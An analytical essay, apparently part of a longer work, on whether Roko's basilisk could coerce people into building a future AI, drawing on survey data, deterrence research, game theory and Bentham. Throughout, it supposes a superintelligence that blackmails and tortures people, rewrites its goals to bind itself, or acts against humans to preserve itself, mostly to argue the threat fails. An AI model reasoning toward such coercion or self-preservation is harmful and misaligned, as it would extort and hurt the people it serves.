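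The opposite threat corresponds to the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which is that other gods may have other rules. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes a hypothetical "God of Atheism" who hides to test people's scepticism and tortures believers for ever. Belief and unbelief then both carry a chance of infinite loss, and the calculation no longer favours either, because an infinite loss multiplied by any chance, large or small, is still infinite.

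*Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* considers how much the basilisk owes to older religious arguments of this kind. The basilisk's punishment is usually finite, though, and this changes how the objection works. With finite harms, the likelier threat counts for more, so threats from two opposite AIs cancel only if they are about equally probable. Showing that an opposite AI is possible is therefore not enough. With a punishment of 50, the target can ignore both threats if *p*<sub>1</sub> × *f*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> × *f*<sub>2</sub> differ by less than 0.2. With a punishment of ten billion, the target could not ignore both if the difference were more than one in a billion. Nobody can estimate the behaviour of future AIs so precisely, or even know which of the two products is larger. Against very large punishments, it is therefore safer to argue that nobody can tell which threat gives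 the stronger incentive than to claim that the two cancel.

In *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a discussion on Less Wrong, one participant answered the objection by arguing that developers build AIs for some purpose rather than picking them at random from all possible minds, which makes some kinds much likelier than others. Another suggested that nearly every AI would benefit from donations to AI research, but then doubted that this settled anything, since an AI might punish people for not having served it in particular. The first reply has some merit, because an AI that resents having been created seems a less likely product of a research project than one that is glad of it. But it does little to make Roko's AI probable, since most AIs that people build for a purpose would presumably have no interest in punishing anyone for the past.

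Defenders of Pascal's wager have also tried to justify leaving out the more exotic gods. *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* (2020) argues that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for considering only one religion. It accepts that this leads to several Pascals, including Jewish, Christian and Muslim ones, who bet on different religions. If the same were true of AIs, people might reasonably consider only the threat from the project that those around them believe in, and people in different places would then work against each other on rival projects.

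A similar problem arises for finite threats with tiny probabilities. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Miller and colleagues describe as a finite version of the wager, someone threatens an astronomically large harm unless the victim hands over some resources. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but the harm is so large that her expected loss from refusing is still greater than what the mugger demands. In Miller and colleagues' example, an AI that values only paperclips gives in to a stranger who claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips everywhere, although it puts the chance that the threat is genuine at about 10<sup>-12</sup>. If a human target thought the basilisk's threat had the same chance of being genuine, giving up 10 units to avoid the punishment would be worthwhile once the punishment was worse than 10<sup>13</sup> units.

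One reply is that more extravagant threats deserve less belief. If the probability falls at least as fast as the harm grows, a bigger threat is no more frightening than a small one. Another reply is that there may be a limit to how badly things can go for one person. If the target could lose at most 1,000 units of well-being, she should never give up 10 to avoid a risk below 1 in 100. The basilisk is also weaker than the mugging in one respect, because its target has to guess what the AI wants, while the mugger tells his victim in person.

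According to RationalWiki's article, ten years after his post Roko compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and said that the many gods objection refuted both.

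## Evidence on whether unseen or distant punishment changes behaviour

A target contributes only if she thinks the punishment is likely enough and bad enough to outweigh what she would give up by contributing. Few people have had reason to consider whether they believe in Roko's basilisk, and nearly all the direct evidence comes from readers of one forum. Research on criminal punishment, religion and health campaigns covers far more people, but none of the punishers or dangers in those studies is much like Roko's AI.

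### How many readers were afraid

The first reports of fear date from the original thread, where, according to *Roko's basilisk*, Roko mentioned that at least one person at the Singularity Institute had already had nightmares about such a scenario. When Yudkowsky deleted the thread, he wrote that it had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Less Wrong readers who could not discuss their fear on the forum later emailed RationalWiki's editors for help, and the editors wrote their article partly in reply. Some of these readers were frightened even though they thought the idea was silly.

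Such reports establish that a few people suffered, but not how many. The best count comes from a survey of Less Wrong's present and former community that ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports 3,083 respondents, about half of whom answered the questions about the basilisk. When asked whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about it, 142 people (8.8 per cent) answered yes, 189 (11.8 per cent) answered yes, "but only because I worry about everything", and 1,275 (79.4 per cent) answered no.

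Even a moment's unease counted as anxiety in the survey, and most of the worry was brief. Asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, 804 people gave a length of time, and 711 of them chose an hour or less. The other 93 had worried for a day or more, including 13 who had worried for a month or more. Only 331 people reported anxiety, so many of the 804 probably counted simply thinking about the problem as worrying. At the time of the survey, 29 people were worried, and another 60 said they worried about everything. Anxiety about the basilisk was more common among respondents with an anxiety disorder, especially those with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

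Fewer people accepted the argument than had felt anxious about it. 75 respondents (5.1 per cent) called it correct without qualification, 339 said it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 1,055 rejected it. The figure of 75 may be too high, since eight of them had also said that they did not know what the basilisk was, and a few per cent of people will agree to almost anything in a poll. Only about half of the 75 thought that arguments of this kind were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, which would be surprising if they expected an AI to punish them.

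The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages cannot be applied to all Less Wrong readers, still less to the public. A newcomer would probably find the threat less frightening than the respondents did, because this community already took powerful AI seriously and many of its members accepted the ideas about copies and prediction that the threat depends on. Since about four in five respondents felt no anxiety, the basilisk is unlikely to frighten many people elsewhere.

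### Whether the frightened gave more

The 2016 survey also covered donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), which are the nearest thing to a contribution in Roko's sense. People who called the argument correct were about twice as likely to have donated as people who rejected it. The same was true of people who had ever worried about it, compared with those who had not. At first sight, this fits Roko's second premise.

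The survey's analyst offered a more ordinary explanation. Anyone capable of worrying about the basilisk is probably worried about AI in general, and people with that general worry give to an institute that works on AI's dangers. Giving could also lead people to the argument, because donors spend time among people who discuss such ideas and so are more likely to have heard it. The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether anyone began to give, or gave more, after hearing of the threat.

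The amounts donated are evidence against the threat as the reason for giving. Those who called the argument correct had given $6,601 in total, or about $88 each. They made up about 5 per cent of respondents and gave about 5 per cent of all the money reported. Among people who had worried, the most common donation was $10. Roko's AI was supposed to punish donors who gave less than their entire disposable income, so someone who believed in it and was trying to escape punishment would be unlikely to stop at $10. However, a single false report of a large gift could change these figures considerably.

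Bensinger observed that nobody had produced an example of the basilisk being used to raise money, and this still seems to be true. There also seems to be no documented case of a person who went to work on AI because of the threat. Such a person might keep quiet about the reason, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that there are none. It is better evidence that there are few, given how much people have written about the affair since 2010.

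### Fear that led away from contributing

Roko is the clearest case of someone who said he was acting on the threat. It led him to look for the cheapest way to avoid punishment, and he said he was pursuing a lottery scheme of his own. The scheme would have cost him the price of a ticket and given AI research nothing unless he won.

In 2025, The New York Times reported on a more extreme case, that of Ziz LaSota, a blogger with a small following known as the Zizians. LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk, and wrote on the blog about coming to believe that anyone who kept trying to save the world would be "tortured until the end of the universe" by unfriendly AIs acting together. This reverses the basilisk's threat, since LaSota feared that hostile AIs would punish a person for helping, much like the rival AI that punishes its own creators.

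The group is better known for killings that press reports have linked to it. In a letter from jail quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), LaSota's associate Michelle Zajko denied that she and her friends were a "murder cult" or had murdered anyone. When the article appeared in May 2025, nobody had charged Zajko over her parents' deaths, and LaSota was facing a trespassing case in Maryland and was wanted on a warrant in Pennsylvania. The blog passage about fear of AIs shows that a person can take a threat of this kind very seriously and draw from it a conclusion that no benevolent AI would have wanted, but it cannot show that the fear led to violence.

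### Certainty and severity in criminal punishment

Daniel Nagin (2013), reviewing research on crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people considerably more than the severity of the sentence. The evidence for certainty comes largely from studies of policing, such as experiments that send extra officers to places with a lot of crime. Making long sentences even longer appears to deter few additional crimes. Offenders therefore do not seem to treat certainty and severity alike, whereas in the target's calculation, *p* × *f* × *D*, doubling the chance of punishment has exactly the same effect as doubling the harm.

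More severe punishment does change behaviour when people are sure that the threat is real. In 2006 Italy released more than 20,000 prisoners early, on the condition that anyone who committed another serious offence within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Two people convicted of the same crime could therefore face different penalties for reoffending, because one had entered prison later and had more time left. In *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova (2009) compared such people over the first seven months after release and found that each additional month of expected sentence lowered the chance of reoffending by about 1.3 per cent.

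The released Italians knew which acts would send them back to prison and for how long. They had also just been in prison, so they had no doubt that the state existed and imprisoned people. Nobody has seen the basilisk punish anyone, and its targets can't infer anything from the lack of punishment so far, because the punishment isn't due until after the AI is built. They therefore have to estimate *f* from argument alone.

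Popular versions of the basilisk make the punishment enormous to compensate for a low *f*. If people respond to the basilisk as they do to the law, doubling the harm from 50 to 100 should influence a target less than doubling her estimate of *f* from 0.1 to 0.2. This comparison becomes unreliable for endless torture, because no study of prison sentences involves anything nearly so bad.

### Gods who punish

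Religious belief is a closer comparison in one respect, because believers cannot see the punisher either. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Beth Singler treats the expectation of a superintelligence with its own aims as "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns of thought among people who consider themselves secular.

*Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* (Azim Shariff and Mijke Rhemtulla, 2012) used surveys of 143,197 people in 67 countries. When the analysis included both beliefs, crime rates were lower in countries where more people believed in hell and higher where more people believed in heaven. This pattern is consistent with threats deterring crime better than promises, but because the study compares countries, it cannot show that believers in hell are the ones who refrain from crime. The two beliefs also tend to occur together, which makes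 their effects hard to separate, and countries differ in many other ways that influence crime or how reliably the police record it.

In *Moralistic Gods, Supernatural Punishment and the Expansion of Human Sociality* (2016), Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues asked 591 people in eight communities, from Siberia to Vanuatu, to divide coins between two cups. The coins in one cup went to a distant stranger of the same religion, and those in the other to the player or to someone from the player's own community. For each coin, the player silently chose a cup and then rolled a die, which determined whether the coin should go into that cup or the other one. Nobody else could know which cup the player had chosen, so no single roll could reveal cheating. With honest play, each cup would receive about half the coins on average. People who thought of their god as more punishing and better informed about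 human thoughts and deeds put more coins in the stranger's cup.

*Moralizing Gods, Impartiality and Religious Parochialism across 15 Societies* (Lang et al., 2019) extended the games to 2,228 people and again found that belief in such gods was associated with fairer treatment of distant fellow believers. The researchers did not assign anyone a religion, though, so a stricter upbringing, for example, might have produced both the belief and the fairness.

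Experiments that remind people of a god could settle which causes which, but their results have been unreliable. In *God Is Watching You* (2007), Shariff and Ara Norenzayan had people unscramble sentences and then decide how much of $10 to leave for a stranger. In the first experiment, with 50 participants, those whose sentences included religious words such as "divine" and "sacred" left $4.22 on average, and the others left $1.84. Cassandra Gomes and Michael McCullough repeated the test in 2015 with a larger sample and an analysis plan registered in advance, and found no such effect.

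The studies of existing belief make it plausible that people behave better when they expect an unseen being to punish them. But a believer thinks that the god exists now and is watching, and she has usually learned its rules from parents, clergy and scripture. Neighbours who share the belief may also punish her for breaking them. A basilisk target has at most an argument she read online, in a community whose best-known member told her to ignore it. Players in the games also had only a few coins at stake at a time, whereas Roko's AI wanted everything a donor could spare.

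### Frightening messages

Health campaigns often try to change behaviour by describing what will happen to people who smoke, drive drunk or skip a vaccination. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 127 articles on such messages, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, a frightening message changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations compared with a milder message or none. This effect is modest, and means that about 61 per cent of people who received a frightening message would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the message made no difference.

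The details give less reason to think the basilisk's threat would work. The messages worked better when they also told people that they could do what was recommended and that doing it would protect them. Nobody can honestly promise a target of the basilisk that contributing would protect her, because nobody knows how a future AI would behave. Frightening messages were also better at getting people to do something once than at getting them to keep doing it. Giving up one's disposable income or changing career takes years, unlike getting a vaccination, which takes an afternoon. The respondents in the 2016 survey who worried for an hour or less would have stopped being afraid long before then.

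The analysis found no conditions in which fear reliably made people do the opposite of what a message recommended. This is only weak evidence that the basilisk's threat would not backfire, because an AI that chooses whom to punish differs from a danger like lung cancer. Its targets may resent the threat, and they can refuse to cooperate or try to stop the AI from being built.

### Being polite to chatbots

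Some people who say "please" and "thank you" to AI systems give fear of a future AI as their reason, at least partly as a joke. In early 2025, TechRadar reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people by its publisher, Future, in which 67 per cent of American AI users said they were polite to chatbots. Most of them said it was the right way to behave, but about 12 per cent of the American users said they were polite in case of a robot uprising.

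This is probably the closest the general public comes to being influenced by the basilisk, since these people say they are changing their behaviour now because of what an AI might do to them later. Some were surely joking, and others may have been polite out of habit and thought of the reason afterwards. Even those who meant it need not have thought punishment likely. If typing "please" lowers a person's welfare by 0.001 units and the punishment would lower it by 50, typing it is worthwhile whenever she puts the chance of punishment above 1 in 50,000. A contribution to building the AI that lowers her welfare by 10 units requires a chance above 1 in 5, which is ten thousand times higher.

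## Carrying out the threat once the AI exists: what it gains and what could bind the AI

Suppose an AI of the kind Roko imagined now exists, and some people who could have helped build it did not. The AI has to decide whether to punish them for a choice they have already made.

### Solving the game backwards

The simplest version of the game has one target and an AI that will arrive whether or not she contributes, though sooner if she does. She chooses first. If she contributes, the game ends. If she doesn't, the AI eventually arrives and either punishes or spares her.

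| What happens | Value to the AI | Value to the target |
|---|---|---|
| She contributes | 120 | −10 |
| She does not, and the AI spares her | 0 | 0 |
| She does not, and the AI punishes her | −60 | −50 |

The AI counts everyone's welfare equally, including hers, and assigns zero to a history in which it arrives late and punishes nobody. Her contribution makes the AI arrive earlier, which is worth 130, but lowers her welfare by 10, so the AI values the result at 120. Punishing her lowers her welfare by 50 and uses resources that could have done 10 units of good elsewhere, for a total of −60.

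Game theorists solve such a game by starting with the last choice and working back. If the target has not contributed, the AI gets 0 by sparing her and −60 by punishing her, so it spares her. She can work this out in advance, so she is choosing between −10 if she contributes and 0 if she doesn't, and she keeps her money. The AI would much rather have had the 120, but that outcome is no longer available by the time it can act.

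This is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's objection that an AI that carries out the threat "expends resources at no gain to itself". He used causal decision theory, in which a rational agent weighs only what its act will cause. Punishment cannot cause a donation that was due decades earlier. He added that several rival theories of rational choice dispute this way of judging an act. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* similarly argues that the usual purposes of punishment, such as deterrence, rehabilitation and enforcing cooperation, do not seem to apply to people from the distant past, which leaves only something like revenge.

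Punishing the target would score −50 even if it used no resources, because the AI counts her suffering. A superintelligence that cared nothing about her would lose only a tiny share of its resources by punishing her, but it would gain nothing in return.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a Less Wrong post that defends the minority view that the threat could succeed, suggests that the AI could reduce its losses by torturing people only in a small, randomly selected share of possible universes. In the example, a target who is certain that the AI will arrive would comply if she put the chance of punishment just above 0.2. If the AI punished 21 per cent of the time, its expected loss from a refusal would fall from 60 to 12.6. That would make the policy worth adopting if the AI could do so before she chose. Once she has refused, however, the AI still does better by sparing her than by taking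 a 21 per cent chance of punishing her.

### Threats that survive only because nobody tests them

Roko's threat passes the most familiar test in game theory, Nash equilibrium, which requires that neither side could gain by changing only its own plan. If the AI plans to punish a refusal and the target plans to contribute, she would lose 50 instead of 10 by switching to refusal. The AI would gain nothing by changing its plan, because she contributes and it never has to punish her. The pair of plans in which she refuses and the AI spares her is also a Nash equilibrium.

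The first equilibrium depends on the AI's plan to punish a refusal that never happens, but if she did refuse, the AI would prefer to spare her. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter requirement that rules out such equilibria. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point where the player about to move knows everything that has happened so far. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' plans are best responses to each other in every subgame, including those the players never expect to reach. The AI's choice after a refusal is a subgame, and punishing is not its best response there. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is the one in which she refuses and the AI spares her.

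Singh's *Subgame Purrrfection* introduces the idea with ultimatum bargaining. One player proposes how to divide a sum, say £10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If he rejects it, neither player gets anything. The second player may threaten to reject any offer below £5. But if he is offered £1, accepting leaves him £1 better off than rejecting, so the threat is not credible if he cares only about money.

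In experiments, many people do turn down low offers, because they care about fairness as well as money. An AI could likewise punish non-contributors if it disliked leaving them unpunished by more than 60 units. A goal of producing the best total results does not include this dislike. The dislike would also have to depend on whether people contributed, because an AI that simply enjoyed making people suffer would readily carry out the threat but would not spare contributors.

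Explicit models of the basilisk as a game are rare. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* (2025), a blog post, adds a reward to the target's calculation and takes follow-through for granted. If *R* is the reward for helpers and *P* the punishment for everyone else, and *p* and *c* are the chance of arrival and the cost of contributing as before, a self-interested person should help when

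*p*(*R* + *P*) > *c*.

With a cost of 10 and a punishment of 50, a reward of 50 would lower the required *p* from 0.2 to 0.1. The AI is not a player in this model, so a target cannot use the inequality to tell whether the AI would follow through.

The post suggests that an AI concerned with its own survival might penalise people who had opposed or neglected it, since military systems are already built to protect themselves and neutralise threats. Self-preservation could give an AI a reason to act against people who were still trying to destroy it. But someone who failed to donate in 2010 is no danger to an AI that already exists, and disarming a real opponent would not require torture.

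### Why benevolence makes the threat weaker

Well-meaning governments have the same difficulty, as the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, and announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that a government that cares about its citizens will protect them once they live there, so they build on the plain and the government pays for the dams.

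Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. It is the best plan at the start, but when the time comes to carry it out, the planner prefers to do something else, even though its goals are the same and nothing unexpected has happened. Householders can ignore the government's warning because they know it will not want them to drown. The basilisk's target can similarly rely on the AI's benevolence. Of the 60 units that the AI loses by punishing her, 50 are her own suffering, so an AI that was indifferent to her would lose only 10. Neither would punish her, but the benevolent AI, which is the kind Roko had in mind, has the stronger reason not to.

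Offering rewards instead of punishments would not help. Suppose the AI could give the target something that raised her welfare by 20 and used up resources worth 10. Giving it to her would produce a net gain of 10, so she could believe a benevolent AI's promise to do so. But the AI would produce the same gain by giving it to someone who had contributed nothing. If the gift used up more resources than it was worth, the AI would give it to neither person. In both cases the AI treats contributors and non-contributors alike, so the expected reward gives nobody a reason to contribute.

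Kydland and Prescott recommended that governments follow fixed rules that are hard to change. A government can adopt such a rule while people are still deciding where to build, and if it makes an exception once, other builders will notice. Most arguments that the basilisk would still carry out its threat rely on one of these advantages, either binding the AI in advance or giving it a reputation to protect.

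### Being believed and then sparing everyone

Yudkowsky also pointed out in 2014 that a blackmailing AI would rather have people believe in its threat than carry it out. Suppose all 100 targets believe the threat, but only 60 contribute and the other 40 refuse for reasons of their own. If each contribution is worth 120, the AI has gained 7,200 by the time it arrives. Punishing the 40 would reduce that total to 4,800, so the AI does best to spare everybody.

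He compared this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which a selfish player does best by betraying another player who cooperates because she trusts him to do the same. The AI's equivalent of betrayal is to let people fear punishment and then punish no one. To rule this out, a target would need very strong knowledge of how the AI makes decisions. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would make the effort to obtain that knowledge, since its only effect would be to give a blackmailer a reason to follow through.

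If someone calls an ordinary bluffer's bluff, people will fear him less next time. The basilisk doesn't run this risk, because its targets all choose before it exists, so none of them can act on learning that it spares them. It doesn't have to lie either, since any fear came from other people's arguments and the AI only learns from old records who acted on it. The readers who were frightened in 2010 therefore gave it no reason to punish anyone. The AI already has the benefit of any donations their fear produced, and punishing those who didn't donate would come too late to change their choice.

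### Commitments made after the choice

The lender in the earlier example made his threat credible with a contract that penalised him for not suing. Thomas Schelling analysed many such devices in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and argued that a party to a conflict can gain power by giving up some of its options. An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees them burn knows that the army will have to fight.

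Commitments like these work only if the other side learns of them before it chooses, and if they are hard to undo. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. The machine fails to prevent an attack because the Soviet leaders have not announced it yet.

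An advanced AI might be able to bind itself more firmly than any army by rewriting its own goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could protect itself from Pascal's mugging by changing its goal so that giving in to an extravagant threat was no longer the best way to achieve it. Muggers who knew this would have no reason to approach the AI.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers a similar case with tighter timing. A researcher has stolen an AI's source code and may release a virus that will do $150 million of damage to each of them unless the AI pays $100 million to deactivate it. He gains by releasing it only if he thinks the chance of payment is above 60 per cent. After the theft, but before he decides, the AI can modify itself to refuse all such demands. This might still influence him if he can foresee it, because he has not yet acted.

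The basilisk makes the threat, but it can bind itself only after the people it threatens have acted. If it arrives in 2060 and rewrites its goal so that it must punish the people who gave nothing in 2010, it is still choosing to punish them, just indirectly. Each punishment still leaves it 60 worse off and gets nobody to contribute. An agent that foresees this has no reason to rewrite its goal, however good it is at keeping commitments.

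Roko's word "precommitted" may suggest that an agent can commit itself simply by deciding to. The philosopher Gregory Kavka showed in 1983 why this is doubtful. In his toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon, which would make you painfully ill for a day. You get the money before the time comes to drink, and you may change your mind. Since you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to at midnight. An AI that knows it will have no reason to punish has the same problem, and the basilisk also does not yet exist when it would have to form the intention. Bensinger, in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, called how to formalize precommitment an important part of the unsolved question of what correct decision-making is.

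### Commitments made by the designers

The AI's designers are alive at the same time as its targets, so they could make the commitment on its behalf. They might write a clause into the AI's goal that requires it to punish non-contributors, and publish the code so that people could check. If the clause penalised the AI by more than 60 for each non-contributor it spared, the AI would carry out the threat.

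Such a clause can look attractive in advance to designers who care about total results. Suppose a target would give nothing without the threat and has a probability *q* of giving in to it. The clause then has an expected value of 120*q* − 60(1 − *q*), which is positive if *q* is above one third and equals 102 if *q* is 90 per cent.

The designers would have to make the clause last. A superintelligence that regarded it as an outside restraint on its real goal would have a reason to remove it, since doing so would save 60 for each non-contributor. The clause would therefore have to be part of what the AI ultimately wanted. This would be difficult, because the designers would have to install a desire to torture people in a mind more capable than their own, and rely on that desire to stay confined to the intended targets.

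The designers would also have to resist deleting the clause. Just before launch, all the contributions that could speed up the AI have come in, so the clause can now only cause suffering. Benevolent designers would then remove it, for the same reason that the government builds the dams. A target who foresees this will not fear the published code. To convince her, the designers would have to bind themselves as well, perhaps by handing control of the launch to somebody who would not allow changes.

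Even if the designers could do all this, they could just as well build another AI, as Yudkowsky answered. The clause is worth including only if it brings in contributions that they could not get by ordinary means, such as paying people. Publicly threatening to torture anyone who does not give money is also extortion, and would give governments a good reason to shut the project down. The designers would be living criminals, and anyone they threatened could report them to the police.

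A cruel designer could still build a punishing AI, as could one who believes that such an AI is inevitable and that he had better be the one to build it. People like the ten potential contributors could produce one because each expected the others to. But if the builders can include the clause, they can also leave it out, and they would then have nothing to fear unless some other group built a punishing AI anyway. The probability of follow-through would in that case depend on the motives of particular people, not on the reasoning of a benevolent superintelligence.

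### How a reputation can make threats credible

People often carry out threats at a loss because others are watching. A shop that prosecutes every thief may spend more on lawyers than it recovers in goods, but it will lose less to theft next year. Selten examined this reasoning in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) and found it surprisingly hard to justify.

In Selten's game, a chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain gets 5 and the rival 1. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing. The chain can gain from a price war only if it frighten off later rivals. In the last town there are no later rivals, so the chain will share. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't change what happens in the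 twentieth, so the chain has no reason to fight there either, and the rival knows this. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. Selten found no fault with the logic, but he thought that in practice a sensible chain would fight the early rivals to deter the rest, and he called this conflict a paradox.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (David Kreps and Robert Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1982) showed that a little uncertainty can remove the paradox. Suppose the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain is "tough", meaning that it always fights, even at a loss. An ordinary chain can then gain by fighting early on, because fighting keeps rivals thinking that it may be tough.

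Their solution works with the basilisk's numbers if the threatener faces its targets one at a time and each target sees what happened to the earlier ones. Suppose there are two targets, who both start by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the threatener is tough. An ordinary threatener has no one left to deter after the last target, so it will spare her if she refuses. She therefore contributes only if she thinks the chance that the threatener is tough is above 20 per cent.

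Now suppose the first target refuses. If the threatener spares her, the last target learns that he is not tough, and she refuses too. If an ordinary threatener were certain to punish, on the other hand, a punishment would reveal nothing. The last target would still put the chance of toughness at 10 per cent, and would again refuse. In equilibrium an ordinary threatener punishes the first target with a probability of four in nine. The total chance of punishment is then

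0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5,

and a tough threatener accounts for 0.1 of that 0.5. After seeing a punishment, the last target therefore puts the chance of toughness at exactly 0.2. At that point she is indifferent, and in equilibrium she contributes half the time. Half of 120 is 60, which is just what the punishment cost.

The first target therefore faces a 50% chance of punishment if she refuses, so she contributes, even though she thinks there is a 90% chance that the threatener is ordinary and would prefer not to punish her. She would contribute as long as she thought the chance that the threatener was tough was above 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2), and each additional target multiplies this threshold by 0.2. With 20 targets, a 1 in 1,000 chance is enough to make the first 16 contribute, so the threatener collects from those 16 without punishing anyone.

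The large effect of a small doubt does not carry over to the basilisk, even though few people could be 99.9 per cent certain that a future AI would not be tough. A small doubt has that effect only because an ordinary threatener wants to impress later targets, and all of Roko's targets choose before the AI has punished or spared anyone. However many of them there are, each is in the position of the last target in the game, who contributes only if she thinks the chance that the AI is tough is above 0.2.

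A reputation can be worth protecting even when targets have no doubts about how tough the threatener is, if nobody knows which target will be the last. Suppose that after each target there is a probability *d* that another will follow, and that targets contribute as long as the threatener has punished every past refusal. By punishing a refusal, the threatener then loses 60 but preserves future contributions worth 120 × *d*/(1 − *d*) on average. Punishing is worthwhile if *d* is above 1/3. For contributions to the AI's own construction, *d* is zero, because the AI has to be built only once.

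### Who would be watching a first superintelligence

A reputation for punishing non-contributors would therefore have to help the AI with other threats. The AI would lose 60 for each person it punished, so each punishment would be justified only if seeing it improved someone else's behaviour by more than that.

Humans who live alongside the AI are the most obvious audience for the punishment. The AI might want them to obey its laws or work on its projects, and they might take its commands more seriously if they had seen it punish people for failing to act in 2010. But it could make the same impression by announcing a law and punishing the first person who broke it. This would take no more effort, and people would know exactly how to stay safe. Punishing people for ignoring a demand nobody sent them would suggest that obedience offers little protection. An AI powerful enough to prevent disobedience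 would also not need to frighten people into obeying.

An AI may also have a reason to be lenient if people's cooperation is valuable to it. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) models a superintelligence that wants only to acquire resources and gives human welfare no weight. If it has rivals, it restrains itself because people would otherwise move to another AI's territory. If it has no rivals but is patient, it still takes only part of what people produce, because taking more would make them less willing to produce. If it has no long-term stake in human output, people can threaten to produce only enough to live on, and the AI does better by paying them in advance.

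Thompson does not discuss the basilisk, but his results are relevant to the AI's reputation. Most of the people in such a world would not have contributed to building the AI, or would be the friends and descendants of people who had not. If the AI began by torturing non-contributors, it would harm its own suppliers and, if it had rivals, drive those suppliers away. This argument depends on the AI needing what humans produce. If machines could make everything it wanted more cheaply, it would not have this reason for restraint, but it would also have little use for a reputation among humans.

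In the simplest version of Thompson's game, the humans make the threat. The AI decides whether to trade or steal, and the humans then decide whether to punish theft. Sanctions deter the AI only if the humans would impose them, and doing so may harm the humans more than the theft did. In that case, they would be in the same position as the basilisk facing a target who has already refused.

An AI that expected to need help building its successors might carry out the threat to show people that refusing was dangerous. But it could demand that help openly when it needed it, and enforce the demand. If it expected a successor to replace it, it might have more reason to discourage punishing earlier beings for not having done enough, because by that standard it could itself be at fault for every year in which it failed to build something better.

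Other powerful agents, such as superintelligences that had arisen on other planets, could also be watching. An AI likely to come into conflict with them might want to be known for carrying out its threats, but they would probably learn more about this from its design, or from its dealings with agents of similar power, than from its treatment of helpless humans. Some of them might also object to the punishment. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, an anonymous post, considers an AI that expects to lose one millionth of the region it could otherwise control, because a friendlier superintelligence would attack it for torturing people. Its policy would be worthwhile only if it increased the AI's chance of existing by at least as much. The post suggests that a millionth is probably far too high an estimate of this risk, since such civilisations may be too far apart ever to meet. If so, a reputation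 among them would also be useless.

RationalWiki's article suggests that the AI might refrain from torturing people in case it was being tested. It could not prove that it wasn't in a simulation run by a still more powerful AI to see how it would treat the humans in its power. A tester might instead want to see whether it was ruthless enough, but anyone testing an AI before trusting it with real people seems more likely to be looking for signs of cruelty.

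## The utilitarian reasoning for punishing after the fact

Neither a commitment nor a reputation gives the AI a reason to punish people for not having contributed, once it is too late for them to do so. It might still punish them if it thought this was right. Roko believed a utilitarian would think so, and the utilitarian literature on punishment is old and detailed enough to test his claim against.

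### Bentham on useless punishment

Jeremy Bentham, one of the founders of utilitarianism, wrote in "Cases Unmeet for Punishment", a chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), that "all punishment in itself is evil", so a utilitarian should allow it only if it can be expected to prevent something worse. He held that punishment fails this test when it is groundless, inefficacious, unprofitable or needless.

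Bentham called punishment groundless if the act did no harm on the whole. A utilitarian compares what a person did with what she could have done, so he can't excuse her for keeping her money on the ground that she only left things as they were. In the example of the single target, her refusal made the world 120 units worse than if she had contributed. But Bentham also called punishment groundless if the act brought a benefit greater than its harm. This would excuse someone who gave the same money to a hospital that did more good with it, or someone who refused to help a reckless project, since even a small rise in the risk of extinction can outweigh years of delay.

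Inefficacious punishment is punishment that cannot prevent the act. Bentham's first example is an *ex post facto* law, which sets a penalty only after the deed. Suppose a parliament decides in June to fine everyone who watered a garden in May. The fines cannot save any of the water used in May. The law is unfair, but Bentham's objection here is that it makes people suffer without preventing anything. An AI that decides in 2060 to punish people for giving nothing in 2010 is in the same position as that parliament.

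Roko could reply that people sometimes see a retroactive law coming. If the parliament did this every summer, gardeners would learn to guess in May what it was going to forbid in June, and some would put away their hoses. Roko's donors were supposed to guess in the same way. But the gardeners save water because they expect a ban, and collecting the fines afterwards is useful only because it leads people to expect another ban the following summer. An AI that already exists doesn't need anybody to build it again, so it would not have this reason to punish.

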